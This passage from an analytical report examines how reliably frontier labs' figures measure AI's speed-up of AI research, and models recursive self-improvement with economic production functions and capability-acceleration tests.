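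The two code figures are also hard to reconcile. If code output per engineer is eight times its 2024 level and Claude writes 80 per cent of it, the remaining 20 per cent is still 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024. Yet some staff have stopped writing code altogether. Claude's true share may be well above 80 per cent, or there may be much more automatically generated code than before.

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. The company says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad code, but AI-written code tends to be longer anyway. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good, though some disagree.

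Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has nevertheless tried to infer researchers' uplift from the eightfold figure, using assumptions that some of his colleagues dispute. He points out that a strict bottleneck elsewhere would limit the output of code too. If coding took half of an engineer's time before AI, then by Amdahl's law code output could at most double. An eightfold rise means that something else changed too. AI may have sped up the other work, which would clearly be a gain. Staff may instead have moved to projects that need more code, or each line may now accomplish less, and neither of these is clearly a gain.

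To estimate growth in research output from growth in lines of code, an evaluator needs to know how many of the lines are useful and how much research output depends on code. If the elasticity of research output with respect to useful code is 0.5 and nothing else changes, eight times as much useful code would multiply research output by about 2.8 (8 to the power of 0.5). The table shows how this result changes if half of the new lines are padding, or if the elasticity is lower.

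| Elasticity of research output | All lines useful | Half of lines are padding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.25 | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |

The number of agents is an even rougher measure of activity. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time in August 2026. They aren't equivalent to 30,000 employees, because ten agents might work on the same bug and produce one usable fix, or run experiments that nobody reads about. An evaluator would need to know how many of the agents' results staff used, how long people would have taken to produce those results, and how much computing power the agents consumed.

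### Success when somebody else sets the goal

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks the new model to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

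The 52 figure measures the speed of the finished program, not of the researcher. To calculate uplift on this task, an evaluator would compare how long people take to reach a given speed with and without Claude. The figure also depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. There would be much less to gain on code that the company's engineers have already spent months improving. The test is more useful for comparing models, since they all start from the same code, and that comparison shows a very large improvement within a year.

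Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds at real work for its staff. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges each session and counts it as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction.

An evaluator can convert a success rate into a time saving if they know how much time failures take. Suppose a task takes a person 10 hours, and giving it to Claude and checking the result takes 2. If Claude fails, the person does the whole task by hand. With a success rate of 26 per cent, the average task takes 9.4 hours (2 + 0.74 × 10), which saves little time. At 76 per cent it takes 4.4 hours, a speed-up of about 2.3 times. But staff choose which tasks to give Claude, so the success rate can also change as they learn what it does well or start to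 trust it with harder work.

In another test, Claude also had to design the experiments. Anthropic asked Claude agents to find a way for a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one reliably. A score of 0 per cent meant that the strong model only matched its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant that it performed as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 per cent in about a week. The agents reached 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power.

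Two people working full time for a week put in about 80 hours, so the agents had roughly ten times as long. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which let the agents find out whether an idea worked by trying it, but much research has no such score.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tested how well models decide what to try next in research. From sessions in early 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, it picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each to suggest the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

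The judge preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, in 51 per cent of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent. With 129 cases, the 64 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points. Anthropic then repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. In these cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

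Neither percentage shows how Claude would do on an ordinary decision, because Anthropic selected both sets of moments by how well the person had done. The missing number is how often researchers take a wrong turn. If they do so in 10 per cent of decisions, and every other decision is like those in the second set, the judge would prefer Claude's suggestion

(0.10 × 64) + (0.90 × 20) = 24 per cent

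of the time. For Claude to come out ahead in more than half of all decisions, researchers would have to be taking wrong turns in more than two-thirds of them.

Claude could still be useful as an adviser, since a researcher can ignore a bad suggestion. The gain would depend on whether she can tell good suggestions from bad ones before she knows how the session will end. The judge also comes from the same family of models as the contestants and may favour their way of reasoning. It evidently doesn't always do so, given the 20 per cent, but people would need to judge a sample of the cases to measure the bias.

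### What it means for Claude to lead

In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents it as a way for the public to see how much of AI research and development AI itself performs. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* describes the upper levels:

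- **AL3, "collaborates":** AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads":** AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- **AL5:** AI identifies a problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it.

Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. In August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. When Claude "leads" work, therefore, a person still gives it the task and supervises, and Claude doesn't set the direction of research.

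Anthropic compiled the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models for the ratings. The records could overstate AI's share of the work because agents record nearly everything they do, while a conversation between two researchers may go unrecorded.

Rating mistakes could also inflate the share. If Claude wrongly rated one in ten of the tasks below AL4 as reaching that level, a true share of 18 per cent would appear as 26 per cent. Such mistakes must have been rare in February, when the measured share was below 1 per cent. But they are most likely for tasks just short of AL4, which have presumably become more common. Human raters could check a sample from both months without knowing which month each task came from.

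The index also depends on how much weight each task gets. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks, which would take a person 2 hours each, while the other 74 would take 10 hours each. Claude then leads 26 per cent of the tasks but less than 7 per cent of the work measured in human hours. If the weights or the mix of tasks changed between February and August, the index could rise without any task becoming more automated.

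To turn the index into a productivity effect, an evaluator needs to know how much human time a task takes at each level. Suppose an AL3 task takes half as long as it would without AI, and an AL4 task takes a fifth as long. If all tasks are at AL3, the speed-up is 2. If 26 per cent move up to AL4, the average task takes

(0.74 × 0.5) + (0.26 × 0.2) = 0.42

of the original time, a speed-up of about 2.4. In this example, an increase in the index from 0 to 26 per cent makes staff only about 18 per cent faster than they already were. The gain would be smaller still if supervising an agent took longer than expected.

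Anthropic reported alongside the index that, in one week in July, safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power used for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the part used for research driven by AI. Calculating total factor productivity requires the total amount of computing power and its growth rate, which these shares don't show. Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor these measurements, and the evaluators could ask for both figures.

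### OpenAI's research intern and an outside test

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The claim concerns what the system can do, not how much research OpenAI gets from it. A system might complete a three-day task but need so much help that the researcher saves only an hour. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. That figure leaves out failed tasks, which also took staff time. An evaluator would want the total human time across all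 attempts and a comparison with researchers doing similar tasks without the system.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports a test run outside the AI developers. The researchers gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

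Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and authors who have already answered a question in their own way may be hard to please. The result is still an informative contrast with Anthropic's supervision experiment, where the agents could use a score to check their progress. Here they had to produce a finding that experts would accept. If an agent writes working code for a study whose conclusion nobody accepts, its lines of code and completed experiments still count as activity, but it has produced almost no research unless a person can rescue the study.

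### What the publishers stand to gain

AI developers have reasons to want high figures. A company that seems to be automating its own research looks like a better investment, and in November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic also sells the tools that it says are making its staff faster. Its chief executive has called on the industry to slow down, and that appeal is more persuasive if AI is advancing quickly.

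AI developers also have reasons to want low figures. Anthropic's safety policy includes thresholds for how much AI speeds up research, and a company that crosses such a threshold may have to add safeguards or justify continuing. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on the staff survey discussed earlier and on internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR noted that outsiders couldn't see the tests or the monitoring.

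The February report played down what Claude could do in research, and the June report emphasised it. The two may be consistent, because Anthropic had a much stronger model by June. An evaluator should find out why a company produced a figure before guessing whether it is likely to be too high or too low. Incentives alone don't prove that a figure is wrong. Anthropic published the unflattering 20 per cent result and warned readers about the eightfold one.

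Commercial secrecy makes either kind of error harder to find. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and interviews with staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

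Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI developers give it access to their models. It was evidently free to reach conclusions awkward for Anthropic. The commentator thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the report showed Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

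The pressure towards low figures will grow if developers agree to limits based on them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's loss curve. Loss is closer to a measure of research output than a count of agents is, but it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve problems. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its models more capable by putting more effort into that stage.

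The table lists the main figures and whether each would probably overstate or understate research productivity if used to measure it.

| Figure | What it measures | Likely direction of error | What could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: over 80% of merged code | Claude's share of lines | Too high | Total output, and staff time saved per change |
| Google: over 30% of code in 2025 | Share of code using AI suggestions | Too high | Google's own estimate of engineering speed |
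| Anthropic: 8 times as many lines | Volume of code per engineer | Too high | How much of the code stays in use, and what it was for |
| Anthropic: 30,000 agents | Volume of activity | Too high | Results that staff used, and computing costs |
| Anthropic: training code 52 times faster | Success on a fixed task | Far too high | Time to reach the same speed with and without Claude |
| Anthropic: 76% success on open-ended tasks | Success on tasks that staff chose to delegate | Unclear | Human ratings, and time spent on failures |
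| Anthropic: better next step in 64% of cases | Judgement where the researcher had erred | Too high | A random sample of decisions, judged by people |
| Anthropic: Claude leads 26% of work | Degree of autonomy | Unclear; the rise since February probably exaggerates the gain | Blind human ratings, weights, and human hours at each level |
| OpenAI: automated research intern | Ability to do well-defined tasks | Too high | Human time across all attempts, including failures |
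| Kirgis and colleagues: both results rejected | Success on open-ended research without a fixed score | Too low, since AI can help researchers without working alone | More papers, and reviewers who don't know which work is AI's |

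## Calculating what faster researchers do to the pace of AI progress

If AI made every researcher at an AI developer twice as productive, AI wouldn't necessarily improve twice as fast. Experiments would still need computing power, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. But better AI also makes researchers more productive again. Economists work out the combined effect with a production function for ideas, which relates the rate of technical improvement to the research that goes into it.

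### Why steady progress needs more and more research

In the simplest version of this function, a fixed number of researchers produces the same percentage improvement every year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (working paper 2017, journal version 2020) and found that it failed in almost every case they examined. The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while TFP growth had slowed.

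Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity as percentage growth per researcher. Adding 10 transistors to a chip with 100 is growth of 10 per cent, but adding 10 to a chip with 1,000 is growth of only 1 per cent. Research productivity in this sense can therefore fall even if researchers get as much done as before, because the same percentage gain takes more work.

The economist Charles Jones proposed a version in 1995 that allows for this:

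growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. A 1 per cent rise in effort raises the growth rate by λ per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in the level of technology lowers it by β per cent. For growth to stay steady, the two effects have to cancel out, which means that

growth of A / growth of R = λ / β

This ratio is the return to research. In the chip example, density grew by about 35 per cent a year and research effort by about 7 per cent, so the return was about 5, or five doublings of density for each doubling of effort. Unlike AI, which might do the work of extra AI researchers, a denser chip doesn't do the work of extra chip engineers, so progress in chips did not speed itself up even with such a high return.

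### Adding up research effort

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply Jones's function to AI. They measure research effort by combining researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI that does research. They weight each input by its share of research spending. They use this share in place of the input's elasticity, as economists do with cost shares when they calculate a firm's TFP.

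Suppose a developer spends $100 million on research, of which $30 million goes on researchers, $60 million on experiments and $10 million on running AI. If it has divided the money well, employing 1 per cent more researchers, which costs 0.3 per cent of the budget, adds 0.3 per cent to effort. For all three inputs together,

growth of effort = (0.3 × growth of researchers) + (0.6 × growth of experiments) + (0.1 × growth of AI use)

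This assumes that 1 per cent more of everything gives 1 per cent more effort, which is harmless because effort has no natural unit and λ accounts for any diminishing returns. A more serious problem is that the developer may not be able to buy as many chips as it wants. An extra dollar of computing power would then be worth more than an extra dollar of salaries, and spending shares would understate how much computing power matters. Cunningham and colleagues note that the shares in any case reflect only what the developer believes each input is worth.

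AI developers publish very little of this information. Outside estimates suggest that staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on spending on AI that does research. They assume that total effort triples each year. The estimates for staff and chips give this assumption some support, since the spending shares hardly matter if staff and experiments grow at about the same rate.

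### The condition for progress that speeds itself up

Cunningham and colleagues then ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It depends on three quantities:

- **The return to research** is growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in effort. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so it doubles when the same model takes half the computation to train.
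- **The response of effort to capability** is how much a more capable AI adds to total research effort.
- **The response of capability to efficiency** is how much more capable AI becomes when its developer trains it more efficiently.

Multiplying the three gives the strength of the feedback loop. If the product is greater than one, an improvement in efficiency leads to more than enough extra research to make up for the next improvement being harder, so progress accelerates.

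Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1, because effort triples each year and, by the estimate they use, efficiency does too. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Comparing models' scores with the computation used to train them suggests a capability response of about 6.5, meaning that a model's score rises by about 6.5 ECI points when the natural logarithm of computation rises by 1. Tripling computation therefore adds about 7.1 points (6.5 × ln 3), and they assume that tripling efficiency adds the same amount.

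They have almost no evidence on how effort responds to capability, so they calculate how large the response would have to be. With a return of 1, effort must triple whenever efficiency triples, or growth will slow down. The extra 7.1 ECI points would therefore have to triple research effort, which works out at about 15 per cent per point:

1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

(This is a continuous growth rate. The equivalent rate compounded once per point is nearer 17 per cent.) Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15 per cent.

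To see how close AI developers are, Cunningham and colleagues turn to the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. They assume that AI gave no uplift in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points less than Opus 4.8. The gain per point is then

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 per cent. They conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, particularly since they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

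The loop speeds up progress even if it falls short of the condition. At 9 per cent a point, its strength is 0.56 (0.087 × 6.5). An initial improvement of 1 per cent would eventually lead to a further 0.56 per cent, then 0.32 per cent and so on, adding up to about 2.3 per cent. AI could therefore be speeding up its own development considerably, but progress would still slow down if developers stopped adding staff and chips.

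The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research. Suppose the first eight of the 16 points raised productivity by only 20 per cent, and the next eight raised the uplift from 1.2 times to 4 times. The recent gain would then be 15 per cent a point (ln(4/1.2) / 8), which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the response is probably rising and don't rule out an acceleration soon. The dates and models also don't quite match, because Anthropic's staff were describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. In a note for METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

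### How far the result depends on the inputs

The table varies the inputs one or two at a time. Only the first row comes from Cunningham and colleagues. The last column is the strength of the loop, calculated from unrounded values.

| Assumptions | Gain per ECI point | Gain needed | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold uplift, efficiency triples each year | 9% | 15% | 0.56 |
| Twofold uplift | 4% | 15% | 0.28 |
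| Fourfold uplift, but only for staff, who are a third of effort | 3% | 15% | 0.19 |
| Fourfold uplift, efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 9% | 18% | 0.47 |
| Fourfold uplift, efficiency grows tenfold a year | 9% | 7% | 1.18 |
| Fourfold uplift for staff only, efficiency grows tenfold a year | 3% | 7% | 0.39 |

A twofold uplift is at the upper end of what technical workers reported when METR asked about the value of their work. The third row uses an estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If AI makes staff four times as productive but their computing power stays the same, total effort rises to only about 1.6 times its previous level (4 to the power of one third). This correction applies only if the fourfold figure describes how fast staff work, not how much their research produces.

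The tenfold estimate of efficiency growth reverses the conclusion. It comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and covers every stage of training, while the threefold estimate covers only pretraining and uses models from 2012 to 2023. The broader measure is more relevant because much of the recent improvement has come from later stages. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates growth of 16- to 60-fold a year, which would lower the threshold to between 4 and 6 per cent. But it measures how quickly developers reduce the computation needed to match an existing level of capability. Companies that are catching up can learn from those ahead, so progress at the frontier is probably slower.

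The tenfold estimate is hard to reconcile with the other numbers, however. With a capability response of 6.5, tenfold growth in efficiency would add 15 ECI points a year. Training computation has historically grown four- to fivefold a year, which would add about 10 more, for a total of about 25. Yet the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8 took more than a year. Threefold growth in efficiency fits much better, because the total would be about 17 points a year. If efficiency is growing tenfold, the capability response is probably lower than 6.5. A response of 4.2 would lower the total to 16 points a year, and the gain needed would be 11 per cent, again more than 9.

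Treating efficiency as equivalent to extra training computation may also be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, tests important innovations from 2012 to 2023 on small models and accounts for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency, compared with an estimated 22,000-fold gain overall. Much of the rest depended on scale, meaning that the innovations save more computation in larger training runs. A developer that stopped adding computing power might therefore gain much less from new methods than the past record suggests. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because companies were building them. With a fixed amount of computing power, researchers might look for different methods.

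### Whether better researchers can replace experiments

The calibration describes a small improvement on today's AI. The effect of a large improvement depends on whether more research work can make up for limited computing power for experiments. Better researchers might choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. But some ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and finding this out requires a large experiment that uses a lot of computing power.

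Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution between research work and experiments. If it is above 1, plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits total effort. The table shows how total effort changes when research work increases and computing power doesn't, if each starts with a weight of one half.

| Research work | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2.5 |
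|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times as much | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 100 times as much | 2.0 | 10 | 35 |

The three cases are fairly close together at four times the research work, and would be hard to tell apart from a developer's results, but they are far apart at 100 times. An elasticity of 0.5 caps total effort at twice its original level no matter how much work AI does, much as Amdahl's law caps the gain from faster coding.

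*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate this elasticity from how four AI developers responded to price changes. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers between 2014 and 2024. If the two are good substitutes, developers should have shifted their spending strongly towards computing power. Whitfill and Wu found that they had, and estimated an elasticity of 2.6.

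But leading models also grew enormously over those years, so an experiment at close to full scale used far more computation than before. Whitfill and Wu therefore counted experiments of that size instead of raw computing power. By this measure, experiments had become more expensive relative to researchers, yet developers spent a larger share of their money on them, which suggests that developers couldn't do without experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.1, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

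Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power most of the companies used for research, so they assumed that it was always one third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, a company can run the same number of full-scale experiments every year, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three, though the two sources may define training differently. The first estimate fell from 2.6 to 0.9, just below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing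 prices in another way.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more direct test, giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power, but consider it expensive. METR ran a related test, spending increasing amounts on AI agents that were trying to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress largely stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors continued to make progress at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent. This suggests that extra AI work can quickly run into diminishing returns, although the test covers only one task and the agents' curve comes from a single run.

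### A hundredfold rise in AI's share of research computing

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding inference (running AI that writes code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth need not mean a huge increase in research effort, because the effect depends on how small the share was to begin with.

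Suppose this share of all research spending rose from 0.1 to 10 per cent, and nothing else changed. For every $100 OpenAI used to spend on research, it would now spend about $111, so effort would grow by about 11 per cent. If the share rose from 0.01 to 1 per cent, effort would grow by only 1 per cent.

The larger rise still matters for the calibration. If other inputs triple each year, an extra 11 per cent every six months makes effort grow about 3.7-fold a year. If efficiency still only tripled, the return to research would fall from 1 to 0.84, and the gain needed per ECI point would rise from 15 to 18 per cent. But efficiency may also have grown faster. Cunningham and colleagues leave the 100-fold rise out of their calculation partly because their estimate of efficiency growth dates from 2024, before that rise.

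The rise also strengthens another part of the loop, because a more capable model helps most where a developer uses AI heavily. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions,

response of effort to capability = AI's share of research spending × value of one ECI point

where the value of a point is the percentage increase in computing power for running AI that would be equally useful. Older studies suggest that this is between 15 and 30 per cent. With AI at 10 per cent of research spending, an extra ECI point would therefore add only 1.5 to 3 per cent to effort. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, AI would have to account for at least half of all research spending.

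This estimate of today's response is much lower than the 9 per cent from Anthropic's survey. Part of the difference may come from staff exaggerating their uplift, and part from the formula, which treats a better model as equivalent to more copies of the old one. If a new model can do research that no number of older copies could, the formula will understate its value.

### A newer calibration with a different answer

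Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, reached a less reassuring result in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026). In the paper, the acceleration happens only if both AI takes over research tasks quickly enough that the remaining human work doesn't slow the whole process, and the computing power needed to run AI falls quickly enough that a fixed stock of chips can run more and more AI researchers.

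Tadepalli estimates that AI is taking over tasks about three times as fast as the first condition requires. The estimate for the second condition, a return above 1, is much closer to the threshold. The efficiency of running AI at a fixed level of performance grows about 2.5-fold a year (0.92 in logarithms), and research staff grows about 2.4-fold (0.86). The return is therefore 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.52. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an acceleration.

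Both calibrations put the return to research at about 1, and they differ mainly in the share of the work they assign to AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a slightly better model adds to research now, when people still do much of it. Tadepalli asks what happens as AI's share approaches 100 per cent, when doubling the efficiency of AI would roughly double the amount of research. The loop may therefore be too weak today but become strong enough later.

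Tadepalli's result also depends on what counts as effort. Tadepalli measures growth in effort by staff numbers alone, leaving out computing power for experiments. If effort has instead tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return falls to 0.84 and the second condition fails.

Nearly half of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's result comes from the growth of efficiency. The result combines four estimates of this growth, which range from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. None of the cases in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth led to an acceleration, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Estimates of the return in other kinds of software don't settle the matter, because they range from 0.83 for computer chess to about 1.9 in one estimate for language models. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) review the methods behind such estimates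 and warn that the results can be highly uncertain or unreliable.

We can't tell from the speed of AI progress alone whether the loop has passed the threshold. A company that hires quickly and buys many chips can make rapid progress even with a weak loop. A loop that has only just passed the threshold may look like ordinary progress for some time, especially if each new model takes many months to develop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a very similar condition that includes the delay between an improvement and its use in developing the next model. It also finds that improvements shared between companies can push the whole industry past the threshold when no single company has reached it, so a calculation based on one developer's records could miss the change.

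## Testing whether AI capabilities are improving faster

If AI is speeding up AI research, AI models should improve faster than they used to. An evaluator can look for this without asking staff how productive they feel. She has to show that the rate of improvement has risen, and that neither growth in money, staff and computing power nor a good human idea explains the rise.

The rate of improvement has already risen once, and AI researchers were not an obvious cause. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the change to April 2024 and estimated rates of 8 and 15 points a year, so the estimated increase depends on the date chosen for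 the change.

### Yardsticks and their errors

A flexible curve will always fit past scores better than a straight line, so a good fit doesn't prove a break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later scores. The researchers fitted each curve to early models only, measured its error on models released over the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. Separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks. A single line did best on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools. The measures that accelerated mostly cover maths and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models. Progress in other areas may not have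 accelerated as much.

Indices like the ECI use a model's answers to estimate its ability. In the standard formula,

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, and one more unit of ability raises that to 73 per cent. If the model is already 4 units above the difficulty, another unit raises its score only from 98.2 to 99.3 per cent. A small flaw in the benchmark can hide that difference. The unofficial summary *Section 2* notes that most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version of the index were already too easy for Claude Mythos Preview.

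Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for o1, a model from December 2024, is less than 3 points wide, while the one for GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, is about 6 points wide. The newer interval is wider partly because two older models fix the scale, at 130 and 150, and errors grow with distance from them. Scores also change when Epoch AI re-estimates the index. Cunningham and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.8 one point above Opus 4.7, but the gap was 1.8 points in data from September 2026.

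METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. To estimate it, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and it is running out of them. METR said in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Mythos Preview had already reached that level, so METR could miss a further acceleration.

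### How long a doubling takes to show

Suppose the ECI's growth doubles from 15 to 30 points a year. Scores then rise above the old trend by an additional 1.25 points each month. Suppose also that models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, and that an evaluator flags any model that scores more than 4 points above the old trend.

| Months since the rate doubled | Average points above the old trend | Chance that a new model is more than 4 points above |
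|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 2 | 2.5 | 23% |
| 4 | 5.0 | 69% |
| 6 | 7.5 | 96% |

Record-setting models have stayed closer to Epoch AI's trend line than this, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. But the line is an estimate, and Epoch AI allows for error in it when predicting a range for the next record-setting model. If the rate of improvement had doubled on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released the last model used to fit the trend, a typical model on the faster path would not have scored above that range until mid-November.

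Public scores showed no doubling by September. The highest score at that point was GPT-6 Astra's 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and the old trend predicted 165.3 for the start of that month. But public scores leave out models that developers have trained but not yet released, and a recent acceleration would appear in those models first.

### Anthropic's test

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which means a sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. To test for it, Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, called AECI, which can include unreleased models. It fits one line to its best models before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

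Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the document published with the model that April, reported ratios from 1.86 to 4.28, depending on the date chosen. The range is so wide because it depends heavily on one model. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above an old trend of 13.6 points a year. If the new line starts on the old one at the break and ends at Mythos Preview, then

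slope ratio = 1 + 5.8 / (13.6 × years since the break)

which gives 3.6 for a break two months earlier, 2.3 for four months and 1.9 for six. A single unusually good model can therefore push the ratio past two, which is why the policy requires the acceleration to be sustained.

Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the jump. According to *Section 2*, it gave four reasons, including that it could confidently trace the gains to advances by human researchers. The ratio also measures past progress, so it can't show how much Mythos Preview would speed up later research.

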